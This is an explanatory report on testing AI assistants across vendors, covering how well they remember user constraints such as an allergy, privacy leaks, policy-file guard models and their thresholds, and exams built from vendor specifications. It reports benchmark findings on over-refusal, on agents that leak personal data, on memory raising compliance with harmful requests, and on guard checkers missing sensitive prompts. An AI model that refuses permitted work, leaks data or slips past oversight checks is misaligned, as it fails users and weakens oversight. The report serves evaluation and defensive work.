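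These tests had no condition in which the system was never given the fact, and the results suggest one would have been useful. In one set-up, the fact reached the model in only 0.8% of cases, yet 9.6% of its answers passed, so most of those passes probably didn't depend on memory. Li and colleagues also point out that a system could raise its score by warning every user about everything. GPT-5-mini graded its own answers, but self-grading is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 points.

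The always-visible profile was a text file of at most 200 lines, which a model rewrote after each conversation. It resembles the profile blocks in MacPaw's portable format. But a profile alone is not enough. MemoryOS, one of the six systems, already had one and still scored at most 14.4%, because the decisive fact rarely made it into the text that the model saw. If the new assistant works this way, it might take the woman's allergy into account for a request for "nut-free snacks" but not for a request for macarons.

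### Allergies against other people's wishes

A model may put someone else's wishes ahead of the user's allergy even when the conversation mentions it. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user began by mentioning a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical limitation or a trauma, together with three harmless facts. After some trivia questions, she eagerly asked about something that would put her at risk, with questions such as "Should I book tickets for this thrilling, rare opportunity?" The test used five versions of the conversation, with 337 cases in each.

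When the user was alone, the models passed 75.1% of cases on average. Adding one person who badly wanted the risky activity cut the pass rate by 22.4 points, and adding three such people brought it to 43.2%. The rate fell much less when the three people had unrelated wishes. This last version serves the same purpose as the glasses in the paired test, since it shows that the conflict caused most of the drop and the extra text caused little of it.

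The models could use the information when prompted to. Across six models, the pass rate was 47.8% when two people's wishes conflicted. It rose to 94.6% when the request began with a sentence asking the model to consider the user's personal risks and constraints, but only to 51.5% with an instruction to "be helpful and harmless".

Alberts and colleagues had no control condition in which the risk was absent, but they required a passing answer to mention the risk explicitly. This stops general cautions from passing, such as telling someone with lung disease that climbing Kilimanjaro is hard. It also fails an assistant that replaces the satay with something safe without mentioning the risk. Some answers acknowledged the danger and still recommended the activity, so mentioning a risk doesn't show that the assistant acted on it.

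Llama 3.1 405B judged the answers and also ranked first, with 88.4%, so it may have favoured its own style. The percentages describe models from 2024, but the conversations are still a useful template for tests. An assistant that takes the allergy into account when the woman eats alone should also do so when her partner really wants pad thai.

### Constraints the user never stated

People don't always tell an assistant what matters, but their messages and calendars may contain clues. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) uses app records for 100 invented people that imply facts about them without stating them. For example, pharmacy visits and insurance payments might point to an illness. The 4,810 test cases range from finding one fact to deciding how to handle a request that conflicts with a personal constraint. In one, a user asks, "Should I skip the little pill for a couple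 of days?" The assistant has to work out which pill the user means and why it matters, then refer the user to their doctor.

Each model received all of a person's records in its prompt and answered every question three times. Four cheaper models did badly on the three harder kinds of task: keeping track of changes, inferring patterns in someone's life and acting within constraints. On each of these, none of them got even 10% of cases fully right in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, did much better overall:

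| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average score | Fully right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in one app | 94.78% | 84.85% |
| Acting within personal constraints | 64.16% | 4.76% |
| All tasks | 75.52% | 34.65% |

Inconsistency can't explain the whole gap in the middle row. If marking were all-or-nothing, a 64% average would mean at least 26% of cases were right every time, so many answers must have earned partial credit. To get full credit, an answer must name the constraint, choose a suitable response and cite the evidence, so an answer that protects the user can still miss full credit by not citing the evidence. When the models failed at acting within constraints, the most common error was missing or misjudging the constraint, at 37.5% of failures. Refusing too much accounted for 13.6%.

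The citations help show that a model found the evidence, but they don't replace a run without the records, because a cautious assistant would tell anyone to ask a doctor before skipping a pill. Running the same question with an empty calendar would show how much the records added.

### When context makes an answer worse

A system can also follow a user's preferences too closely. When Cahyono added "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory, all five models left out critical information more often. The share of answers with such omissions rose from 4–16%, depending on the model, to 12–64%. Of the answers with omissions, 78% to 96% gave no sign that anything was missing.

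A test that only checked whether the assistant honoured the preference would count these short answers as successes. But a short answer can still include a warning. When a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asked where to put the generator out of the rain, Gemini's 23-word reply with the preference set still said to keep it at least 20 feet from the house. A tester should therefore put both "keep it short" and the allergy in memory and check that the assistant respects both.

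Cahyono also tested a remedy, using a memory that described an anxious user who liked brevity, together with a request to keep things simple. The model first listed what any user in that situation had to know, without seeing the description of her personality or preferences. It then wrote a short answer that included those points. Gemini's share of answers with a gap fell from 68% to 44%, still far above its usual 16%. Models wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects. It is also unclear how much harm the gaps do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each reply, its plans were about equally good in most conditions, perhaps because it could fill in what was missing.

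Memory can weaken a vendor's own safeguards too. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmless memories about a user's work, hobbies and plans, then made harmful requests. The models complied more often than they did without memory, with relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. In the largest increase, the share of harmful answers rose from 9% to about 31%. Guo and colleagues think the models take a harmless background as a sign of harmless intent. The increase also depended on how the memory system stored and retrieved information, so a vendor's safety results for a model without memory may not hold for the assistant people use.

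Such problems may not appear in a new test account because it has little stored in it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that office assistants and tool-using agents broke rules more often with memory than without, and increasingly often as memory built up. Shuffling the order of the earlier tasks showed that the accumulated content was responsible.

Sometimes the harm is only an irritating answer. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve facts unrelated to the request, and that models then give them too much attention. A tester can check for this by leaving the peanut allergy in memory, asking for help with a bicycle puncture and counting the answers that mention peanuts, which should be zero.

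### Information in the wrong setting

The allergy should affect a picnic menu, and a caterer preparing the woman's lunch may need to know about it. An email to a colleague about the office printer shouldn't mention it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Under this theory, information should flow only in ways that the setting where it was shared allows. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it was shared.

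This differs from sorting facts into secret and public, because what the assistant may share depends on who receives it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's medical appointment. The assistant may tell the human resources department about it, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11. The woman's instruction about shops also sets a condition for sharing, since it allows the information to be shared once she has agreed.

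Testing this requires a list of what the assistant must share to do the job and a list of what it must leave out. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, wrote such lists for 117 scenarios and ran the scenarios on 15 AI agents with access to a person's messages, calendar, shopping list and other apps. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, which is part of a shopping list that also contains personal items. Nobody is trying to trick the agent. Other scenarios use vague requests such as "summarise my list", or a recipient who should receive only part of the information.

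Twelve of the 15 agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios. Leak rates ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini included everything the recipient needed in 96.6% of scenarios, compared with 81.2% for Claude, so a test of task completion alone would have ranked Gemini above Claude despite its leaks.

Refusals can also make an agent look discreet. One agent leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but declined or evaded 41.9%. It leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted (18.8 ÷ 58.1). A tester should report both figures.

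These rates don't predict how often agents leak in daily use, because Goel and Gurevych used a search program that generated scenarios and kept those in which other agents completed the task and leaked. They therefore treat the results as a ranking. Leaks also occur outside their scenarios. CIMemories, a benchmark of what models reveal from stored memories, found inappropriate disclosure rates as high as 69% in leading models, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

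Some leaks contain none of the words a tester would search for. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer survivor whose country's law lets her withhold an old diagnosis from an insurer. She has told a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer, but refers to regular hospital check-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. A judge would need to assess what the recipient could infer from the form.

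People also disagree about what information may be used or shared in a given setting. Human annotators agreed with Gupta and colleagues on whether an item was appropriate for a task in 86.5% of cases, and on who should have access to it in 80.6%. A small difference between two vendors may therefore reflect debatable answers in the key more than how the assistants behave. The woman can avoid this problem for her own allergy by stating in advance whether a pharmacy, a restaurant or a colleague may know about it.

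### What to hold fixed between vendors

A tester comparing two vendors' assistants should give both the same facts and requests, in the same words, because small changes can affect the results. In the experiment by Alberts and colleagues, replacing an eager question with a neutral one raised the average pass rate from 47.8% to 55.3%. Moving the user's constraint from the start of the conversation to the middle lowered the rate for every model tested, by almost 11 percentage points for two of them.

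The tester should also match the age of the fact, both in days and in the number of conversations since the user mentioned it, and the amount of other material in memory. The fact has to be in the same place for both systems, since Li and colleagues' model scored 84% when the fact was in the prompt and no more than 16% when a search had to find it. If one vendor's model had the allergy in its prompt and another's app had it in memory, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of where the fact was placed.

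The condition without the allergy needs an account that has never contained any mention of it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) deleted the chats and memories from test accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, waited 48 hours and asked about the deleted information. All five assistants still revealed some of it. If a tester creates this condition by deleting the allergy from an existing account, the assistant may still use that information, which would make the difference between the conditions look too small.

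A tester can't make different vendors' memory systems work alike. Jarin and colleagues held the same kinds of conversation with five assistants, working 83 personal details about an invented user into ordinary requests. ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the details and Claude 31.3%. They collected the data in June and July 2026, before Anthropic redesigned Claude's memory in August, so the figure for Claude may have changed. Storing less isn't necessarily worse, because a vendor may choose to do so to protect privacy.

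A tester can't see everything that an assistant has stored. On average, the memory that users could view held about 20% less than Jarin and colleagues could find by also questioning the assistant. Questioning was unreliable too. Copilot said that it had not stored a user's birth date, then revealed the date when the researchers asked in a more manipulative way. The APIs don't include the apps' long-term memory, so the researchers had to automate a web browser instead of sending requests through an API.

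The tester can partly work around the problem by running the paired test in two versions. In the first, she puts the allergy in the prompt, which compares how the models use a fact they are given. In the second, she mentions it in an ordinary chat, waits a week and makes the requests in a new chat, which compares the whole products. Suppose both systems warn about peanuts in 30 of 100 cases when they have no information about the allergy. With the allergy in the prompt, system C warns in 95 cases and system D in 85. When the allergy was mentioned only in the earlier chat, C warns in 60 and D in 80.

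C is the better choice for a business that supplies the facts in every prompt, but D is better for the woman. C gives 35 fewer warnings when it has to rely on memory, so the problem is probably in storing or retrieving the allergy. If C can state the allergy when asked, it probably doesn't retrieve it for requests about food, but only the vendor can check which memories the model received.

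## Applying one written safeguard to models from several vendors

The hospital that keeps patients' diagnoses out of its catering orders can rely on each vendor's model to follow that rule, or it can write the rule down once and have a separate model check every order before it goes out. In the second case, the safeguard is a text file that the hospital can keep when it changes vendors, but the file may not have the same effect on every model that reads it.

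### Writing the rule as a policy file

A policy file normally contains definitions, decision rules and examples. The hospital might define the name of an illness as a diagnosis and "no peanuts" as only a dietary need. Its decision rules might block orders that name a diagnosis, require human review of orders that suggest one, and allow the rest. Under these rules, "low-salt lunch, bed 12" is allowed, "lunch for the heart failure patient in bed 12" is blocked, and "renal diet, bed 12" goes to review because it suggests kidney disease. The checking model reads the file and the order, then answers allow, block or review.

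The checking model can be a general-purpose model, such as Claude, or a guard model. Some guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, were trained on a fixed list of hazards. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, read a policy at run time, so the hospital can change the rule by editing the file.

A guard model trained on fixed categories may keep applying them even when its prompt contains a new policy. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, explains that such guards often learn to link surface patterns in the content to fixed labels. Ant Group trained its own guard on the same content under different rules, recalculating the right answer for each set of rules. When the rules changed, this guard was right 74.15% of the time, compared with 64.65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

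Training a guard on policies may also help mainly with policies like the ones in its training. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policy texts to a guard's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with policies from the same area, but only slightly on two others. The hospital should therefore test a guard on its own policy, even if the vendor advertises that the guard can read any policy.

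Guard models that accept a written policy don't all accept it in the same form. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used a full policy with definitions and examples for gpt-oss-safeguard, but a single criterion for Granite Guardian and a single guideline for Google's ShieldGemma. The models' outputs also differ, so *RePolicy* (2026) had to reduce them all to safe or unsafe, and counted one guard's third label, "controversial", as unsafe. A comparison between vendors can therefore depend partly on how the tester converted the policy and the outputs.

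### One frozen policy on four models

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) gave the same policy file to models from four vendors. The file is meant for companies whose developers use AI coding assistants and might paste passwords, customer data or business secrets into a prompt. A checking model reads each prompt before the assistant does. The 106-line file contains instructions on how to answer, eight categories of sensitive content, rules for choosing a verdict, and 12 examples. If the checker takes more than ten seconds or gives an answer the software can't parse, the software blocks the prompt.

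The researchers generated 2,000 artificial prompts, mostly in English and Korean. They kept all prompts built from the same template in the same set so that they wouldn't tune the policy on near-copies of the test prompts. After refining the policy on other prompts, they froze it and ran it on 927 test prompts, of which it was supposed to block 368 and allow 559.

| Checking model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Missed, out of 368 | False alarms | Wrongly stopped, out of 559 |
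|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 96.5% | 13 | 3.0% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 64.1% | 132 | 14.7% | 82 |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 89.7% | 38 | 6.3% | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86.4% | 50 | 1.8% | 10 |

A prompt counts as stopped if the verdict is block or review. With the same file, Llama missed ten times as many sensitive prompts as gpt-oss-safeguard and raised almost five times as many false alarms. Llama's small size can't fully explain this, because Ministral is equally small and did much better.

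According to the abstract, the policy stopped 86.4–96.5% of sensitive prompts "across four different LLMs". This range leaves out Llama's 64.1%, which is in the results table. Someone who read only the abstract would expect the rate to drop by at most about ten points when a policy is moved to another vendor's model, but it dropped by 32 points on Llama.

The comparison probably also favours gpt-oss-safeguard. Park and colleagues refined the policy by running it on validation prompts, studying the mistakes and adding lines to correct them. They don't name the model they used for this, but gpt-oss-safeguard is their primary classifier, and they describe the other three as additions for the portability test. If they refined the policy on gpt-oss-safeguard, the added lines correct its mistakes and not necessarily Claude's. The results therefore show what an organisation might lose by moving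 a policy tuned on one model to another, which is a fairly common situation, but not which model would do best with a policy tuned for it.

The format of a policy matters even on a single model. When Park and colleagues rewrote their prose policy as JSON, a structured data format, the share of sensitive prompts that gpt-oss-safeguard stopped fell from 96.5% to 92.7%. It missed 27 sensitive prompts instead of 13, while false alarms fell from 17 to 7. The total number of errors was similar, 34 with JSON and 30 with prose, but the prose version made fewer of the errors that leak data. The paper also reports a much wider gap in overall accuracy, 90.7% for JSON and 96.8% for prose. The two error rates don't account for that gap, so they are the safer figures to use.

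Some of the errors came from conflicting rules in the policy. Five of gpt-oss-safeguard's 17 false alarms were for realistic but clearly labelled test data. One rule blocks test credentials that follow a real format, and another allows values that are obviously made up, so two models could both follow the policy and reach different verdicts. A tester should look for conflicts like this before comparing vendors.

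### Changing the policy while the content stays the same

Because a checker could catch many passwords without the policy, Park and colleagues tested how much the policy contributed by replacing it with a one-line request to classify the prompt. gpt-oss-safeguard then stopped only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts. When they replaced the policy with unrelated Wikipedia text of the same length, it stopped 59.2%. The policy's benefit therefore came mostly from its content rather than its length.

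A stricter test keeps the content the same and changes the policy so that the correct verdict changes too. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a picture of a naked body that a policy for a family website would block. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this test with 265 images and 28 policies. It paired cases that had the same image but opposite correct verdicts, and gave credit only if the model got both right.

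The table shows this paired score beside F1, a common measure that combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

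Random verdicts would give a paired score of about 25, and always giving the same verdict would give 0. GuardReasoner scored 3.2, so it nearly always gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy. Its F1 was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, so a test with one fixed policy could have ranked it above GPT-5.4, which adapts far better to policy changes.

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs like these, which gives it an advantage on their benchmark. On policies it had not seen in training, it had the best paired score, but Gemini judged 78.3% of individual cases correctly, compared with 69.9% for PolicyShiftGuard. Human reviewers got about 90% right.

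The hospital can build its own pairs from catering orders. It could run "gluten-free lunch, patient has coeliac disease" under its normal policy, which blocks the order, and again under a version that allows the kitchen to be told about coeliac disease. A checker that blocks the order both times may be reacting to the name of an illness without applying the policy.

### Rules with exceptions

The exception for coeliac disease also makes the policy harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name exactly which rules a conversation broke, using policies at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a model could judge each rule separately. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote the policy with invented terms that the model had to learn from the text.

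GPT-5.5 named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the best scorer in the PolicyGuard experiment, did so in 36.8%, 2.3% and 0.0%. The measure is strict because a conversation broke about six rules on average, and a single wrong or missing rule counted as failure. A hospital that needs only a verdict should see fewer errors. But a good result on a policy without exceptions is weak evidence of how the model will handle a policy with them.

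The hospital could ask the checker about one rule at a time and put any exceptions beside the rule they modify. When Zhang and colleagues did this, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's score at the second level rose from 2.3% to 28.4%. The drawback is that a policy with 30 rules needs 30 checks. Exceptions also remain a source of error, because models often applied one when a single phrase seemed to fit, even though other details ruled it out.

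### A real platform's policy

Companies already have long policies that they wrote for people to apply. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave four models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, about 3,000 words with some gaps filled from the rules of the company's moderation software. They compared the verdicts with their own labels for 4,000 posts. On 1,000 posts chosen at random, the models differed considerably:

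| Model | Violations caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |

Only 2.7% of these posts broke the policy, so the gap between catching 67% and 58% is about two posts. The differences in the second column are based on more posts, so they are easier to trust.

On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the same four models performed almost identically. They caught 96–98% of violations, and 87–88% of their flags were correct. A hospital that tested two vendors only on blatant violations could similarly conclude that they behave alike, then find that one stops far more harmless orders than the other.

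Some disagreements came from ambiguity in the policy. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma's explanations more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen's more often cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and they agreed in only 40% of these cases. The hospital can resolve similar ambiguities in its own rule by adding such cases to the file as examples.

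Majumdar and colleagues also tested two guard models, and both did worse than general models from the same families. On posts from verified organisations, none of which broke the policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% using its own categories and 4.5% using Bluesky's policy. Bluesky's policy had some effect, but the general model Llama 4 flagged only 2.0%. Among the random posts, Shieldstral, a guard trained to accept different policies, caught 96% of violations but flagged more than a third of all posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct.

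### The same policy in two languages

An organisation that works in several languages may translate its policy or apply an English one to replies in other languages. Mozilla.ai tested both approaches in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, using 30 questions about asylum, each written in English and Farsi. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered them. Three guardrails then scored each answer twice, once against an English policy and once against an equivalent Farsi version.

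Changing the language of the policy shifted the score from Glider, one of the guardrails, by at least two points on a five-point scale in 78 of 180 cases, though it should have made no difference. GPT-5-nano's pass-or-fail result changed in 10–21% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. GPT-5-nano failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one, while the human reviewer failed none.

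FlowJudge's scores changed by two points in only 3 of 180 cases. It gave most answers high scores under either policy, so this consistency may reflect leniency more than a good understanding of both languages.

Mozilla.ai ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the changes in Glider's scores may be random. Scoring the same answers twice against the same English policy would show how much scores vary by chance.

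Translating the safeguard may also not be enough if people signal secrecy differently in each language. In the PolicyGuard experiment, the most helpful addition was a rule about Korean labels for confidential material. The remaining misses included unlabeled confidential information in other languages.

### Sharing policies between organisations

Organisations can share a safeguard more easily if they write it in the same format. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source format from IBM. Each entry describes a risk and lists what a reply may and may not contain. It also specifies how the application should respond, for example by refusing, giving a partial answer or passing the request to a person.

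One example is a tourism assistant that needs different rules on alcohol in different places. Where adults may drink, the rule on minors forbids explaining how to get around an age check but allows information about the legal drinking age. Where alcohol is illegal, the policy forbids any information about alcoholic drinks but allows suggestions for alternatives. Another tool compares two policies and reports anything that one allows and the other forbids, though a person still has to check its findings.

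In a small trial, a group of legal and technical staff discussed 102 draft policies and reduced them to 80, partly by merging duplicates. In another, three legal experts wrote a new policy and copied the file into Word to edit it. These trials suggest that people without programming skills can use the format, but they don't show that different vendors' models will apply a policy the same way.

IBM's tools can also generate test prompts from a policy, which would save the hospital from writing hundreds of catering orders. The software keeps only prompts that IBM's own Granite Guardian classifies as violations, so the test omits any kind of violation that Granite Guardian fails to recognise. This could make Granite Guardian look better than another vendor's guard, so the hospital should add violations written by its own staff.

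### Why one threshold does not suit two models

Some guards return a number, and the organisation chooses the threshold above which its software blocks the content. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe how their guard computes this number. Before writing its first word, the model has a raw score for "unsafe", *u*, and another for "safe", *s*. The probability of "unsafe" is:

p = e^u ÷ (e^u + e^s)

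If *u* is higher than *s* by 1, p is 0.73. If it is higher by only 0.5, p is 0.62. Suppose two guards rank the hospital's orders the same way, but the gap between *u* and *s* is always twice as large for the first guard as for the second. With a threshold of 0.7, the first guard blocks an order it scores at 0.73, while the second scores the same order at 0.62 and lets it through.

Thresholds for real models can differ by much more. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer help, and the highest threshold needed to keep false alarms at 2% was more than three times the lowest. In *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026), two models needed thresholds of 0.9999 and 0.06 on the same text-sorting task with the same limit on false rejections. Neither study tested safety guards,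 but a guard that turns a probability into a verdict has the same problem.

The hospital should therefore set a separate threshold for each guard. It can run both guards on the same harmless orders and choose thresholds at which each wrongly stops, say, 2% of them. Then it can compare how many violations each guard catches in a new set of orders.

The hospital also has to count false alarms again in the new set. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds with a rule that produced no alarms on 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On new kinds of legitimate task, the guardrail flagged 7.81% of one model's replies and 35.94% of the other's. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a detector to 5% false alarms in one subject area, then applied it to others. The typical rate there was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26–31%. A threshold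 the hospital sets on lunch orders may not suit orders for infant formula.

Some guards have no threshold to adjust. According to Wang and Li, Qwen3Guard returns written labels and offers only a strict and a loose mode. The models in the PolicyGuard experiment also answered in words, so Park and colleagues could not set them to the same false-alarm rate before comparing them.

### Catch rate and false alarms together

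A checker that blocks everything catches every violation, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In the PolicyGuard results, Ministral is clearly better than Llama because it catches more and raises fewer false alarms. The choice between gpt-oss-safeguard and Claude Haiku is less clear. On the test prompts, Claude missed 37 more sensitive prompts but wrongly stopped 7 fewer harmless ones. If all errors count equally, gpt-oss-safeguard is the better choice, with 30 fewer errors in total.

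But 40% of the test prompts were sensitive, which is probably a far higher share than in a normal working day. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts were sensitive and both models kept the same error rates, Claude would miss about 14 sensitive prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard about 4, while Claude would wrongly stop about 180 harmless prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard about 300. Claude would then make fewer errors in total, about 194 compared with 304.

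Which model to choose depends on how bad each error is. In this example, gpt-oss-safeguard prevents ten more leaks but causes about 120 more interruptions, so it is the better choice if one leak is worse than about 12 interruptions. That is probably true for a hospital, and Artificial Analysis recommends putting catch rate first for clinical tools. For consumer chat, it recommends putting more weight on letting safe content through. A tester should report both rates and an estimate of how common violations are, so that each organisation can do its own calculation.

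### Enforcing the rule outside the model

A separate checker works with any vendor's model because it reads only text. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a checker of this kind on models from three organisations, sending each model 520 harmful prompts. Only 4 of the 1,560 attempts ended in a harmful answer, partly because the models refused some of the prompts themselves.

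The hospital benefits most from this independence if it keeps the same checker when it changes the main model. The PolicyGuard results varied widely because the checker changed. If the hospital runs the checker on its own servers, as Artificial Analysis did with gpt-oss-safeguard, the checker won't change unless the hospital updates it.

Even with the same checker, the assistants may not be equally safe. Suppose one vendor's model puts a diagnosis in 2% of its orders and another's in 10%, and the checker catches 90% of the diagnoses from each. Out of 1,000 orders per assistant, the caterer receives 2 diagnoses from the first and 10 from the second. The checker also can't make a model more willing to help. If a vendor's built-in rules lead its model to refuse to write orders that mention allergies, the hospital's policy file won't change that.

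The checker receives only the text that the hospital's software sends it. PolicyGuard judges each prompt without the earlier conversation, so a similar checker would miss a diagnosis that is clear only from two orders read together. Five of gpt-oss-safeguard's 13 misses were prompts such as "use the prod key from vault", which refer to a secret without containing it. If the assistant can also email the caterer, a checker on the order form won't check the email. Showing an outsider that the checker ran requires separate proof.

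The main model can use the whole conversation and can reword an order, for example by writing "low-potassium lunch" where a nurse typed "kidney failure". A checker that can only allow, block or ask for review has to stop the order and leave someone to rewrite it.

Checking also takes time. In the PolicyGuard experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard typically needed 0.67 seconds, but one check in 20 took about 2.4 seconds or longer. Delay matters more for replies than for requests, because the user is waiting and the guard has to act before they see harmful text. Some guards are slower because they write out their reasoning first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared one of these with a guard that gives only a verdict. The verdict-only guard was slightly better at spotting harmful replies, but the reasoning guard was better at spotting harmful requests. The verdict-only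 guard took about 1/150 of the time, so it could check each sentence as the model wrote it.

The hospital can combine the two approaches by putting the rule in each model's system prompt and still running the checker on the orders. A tester should then count the diagnoses in the orders before and after the check. The first count measures how well each vendor's model follows the rule, and the second measures how many diagnoses the caterer would receive.

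## Comparing vendors' built-in safeguards on one exam

The hospital's policy file and checker add a rule from outside the model, but every model also has rules that its vendor trained into it. A buyer who wants to know which vendor's model follows these trained-in rules most reliably can turn a written document into an exam and give every model the same questions.

### From a document to an exam

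Suppose a vendor's specification contains the rule "the assistant must not claim to be human". A tester extracts the rule and keeps the original passage beside it so others can check her wording. Then she checks whether an assistant could break the rule in a single response. It could, so she keeps the rule. She would exclude a duty to report incidents to a regulator, because only the company can carry it out.

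Next she writes several probes that make the rule harder and harder to keep:

- **Direct request:** the user asks, "Are you a person?"
- **Scenario:** a bank customer asks the assistant who is handling her loan.
- **Boundary case:** the assistant is playing a sea captain in a story, and the user asks whether the captain is real.
- **Adversarial pressure:** the user's frightened grandmother will talk only to a human, and the user begs the assistant to say it is one.

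The tester freezes the probes before any model sees them, so she can't later drop questions that a favoured model got wrong. Finally, a judge, usually another model, marks each response against the rule. A mistake at any of these steps shows up in the score as if the tested model had made it.

### A vendor's rules under the vendor's own judge

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave an exam of this kind to 16 models from six developers. They proposed a minimum standard that a vendor could hardly dispute: its model should follow the vendor's published rules, as judged by the vendor's own model. They call this three-way consistency because the company's rules, its model's responses and its model's verdicts must all agree.

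The exam had 20 questions for each of 118 statements. Of these statements, 46 came from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from rules that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. GPT-4.1 proposed situations for each statement, wrote prompts, and used scores for its own responses to guide the search for more prompts. The researchers then chose prompts from across the range of scores so the exam would draw out both good and bad responses.

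Anthropic scored 81.6% for three-way consistency, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The scores hardly changed when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of judges from all three vendors, so they probably aren't due to judges being lenient towards their own vendor's model.

These scores can't be used to rank the three vendors, because each vendor's models were tested on a different set of rules. Google's rules also predate Gemini. OpenAI's score doesn't mean its models break the Model Spec in a quarter of ordinary conversations, because the researchers deliberately included prompts that produce failures.

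Giving every model the same document solves one of these problems, but it can mark a model down for breaking another vendor's rules. The Claude models did well on OpenAI's rules overall but badly on its refusal rule, which asks for a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't help. Claude's refusals were often long and included commentary that could sound judgemental. Users may dislike such refusals, but Anthropic never promised to follow OpenAI's style.

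Sometimes a low score reflects a problem with the rule itself. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, the assistant was supposed to try to prevent the harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if it was wrong, and to offer a disclaimer and generic advice instead. In one test case, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked those answers as violations even though the person in danger needed CPR. Most models scored poorly on this rule, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to its wording and to judges that applied it too literally. A tester should therefore read a sample of failures for every low-scoring rule before blaming the models.

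### Which rules get into the exam

*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) gives a much fuller account of how each step affects the result. The Behavioral Misalignment Metric Suite (BMMS) accepts any written policy and produces a compliance profile for it, so a bank could use it with financial rules and a hospital with its own. SpecEval had already measured leading models against their own vendors' specifications, although Rhodes and Singer believe they are the first to do so.

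They collected eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, Claude's Constitution, European and American rules for financial firms, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which covers transparency. From these they extracted 1,003 obligations, then narrowed the list:

| Step | Obligations left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the eleven documents | 1,003 |
| At least two of three models agree that an assistant could break it in one response or tool call | 489 |
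| Testing it doesn't require asking for prohibited content | 401 |
| Included in the frozen exam | 397 |

Most of the surviving rules came from the two vendors. The models kept 68% of the obligations in the vendor specifications, but only about 25% of those in the financial conduct rules. Regulators usually place duties on firms, even when the duties concern what an AI system tells people. Article 50, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. An assistant can fail to mention in a chat that it is an AI, but it can't break the design duty there.

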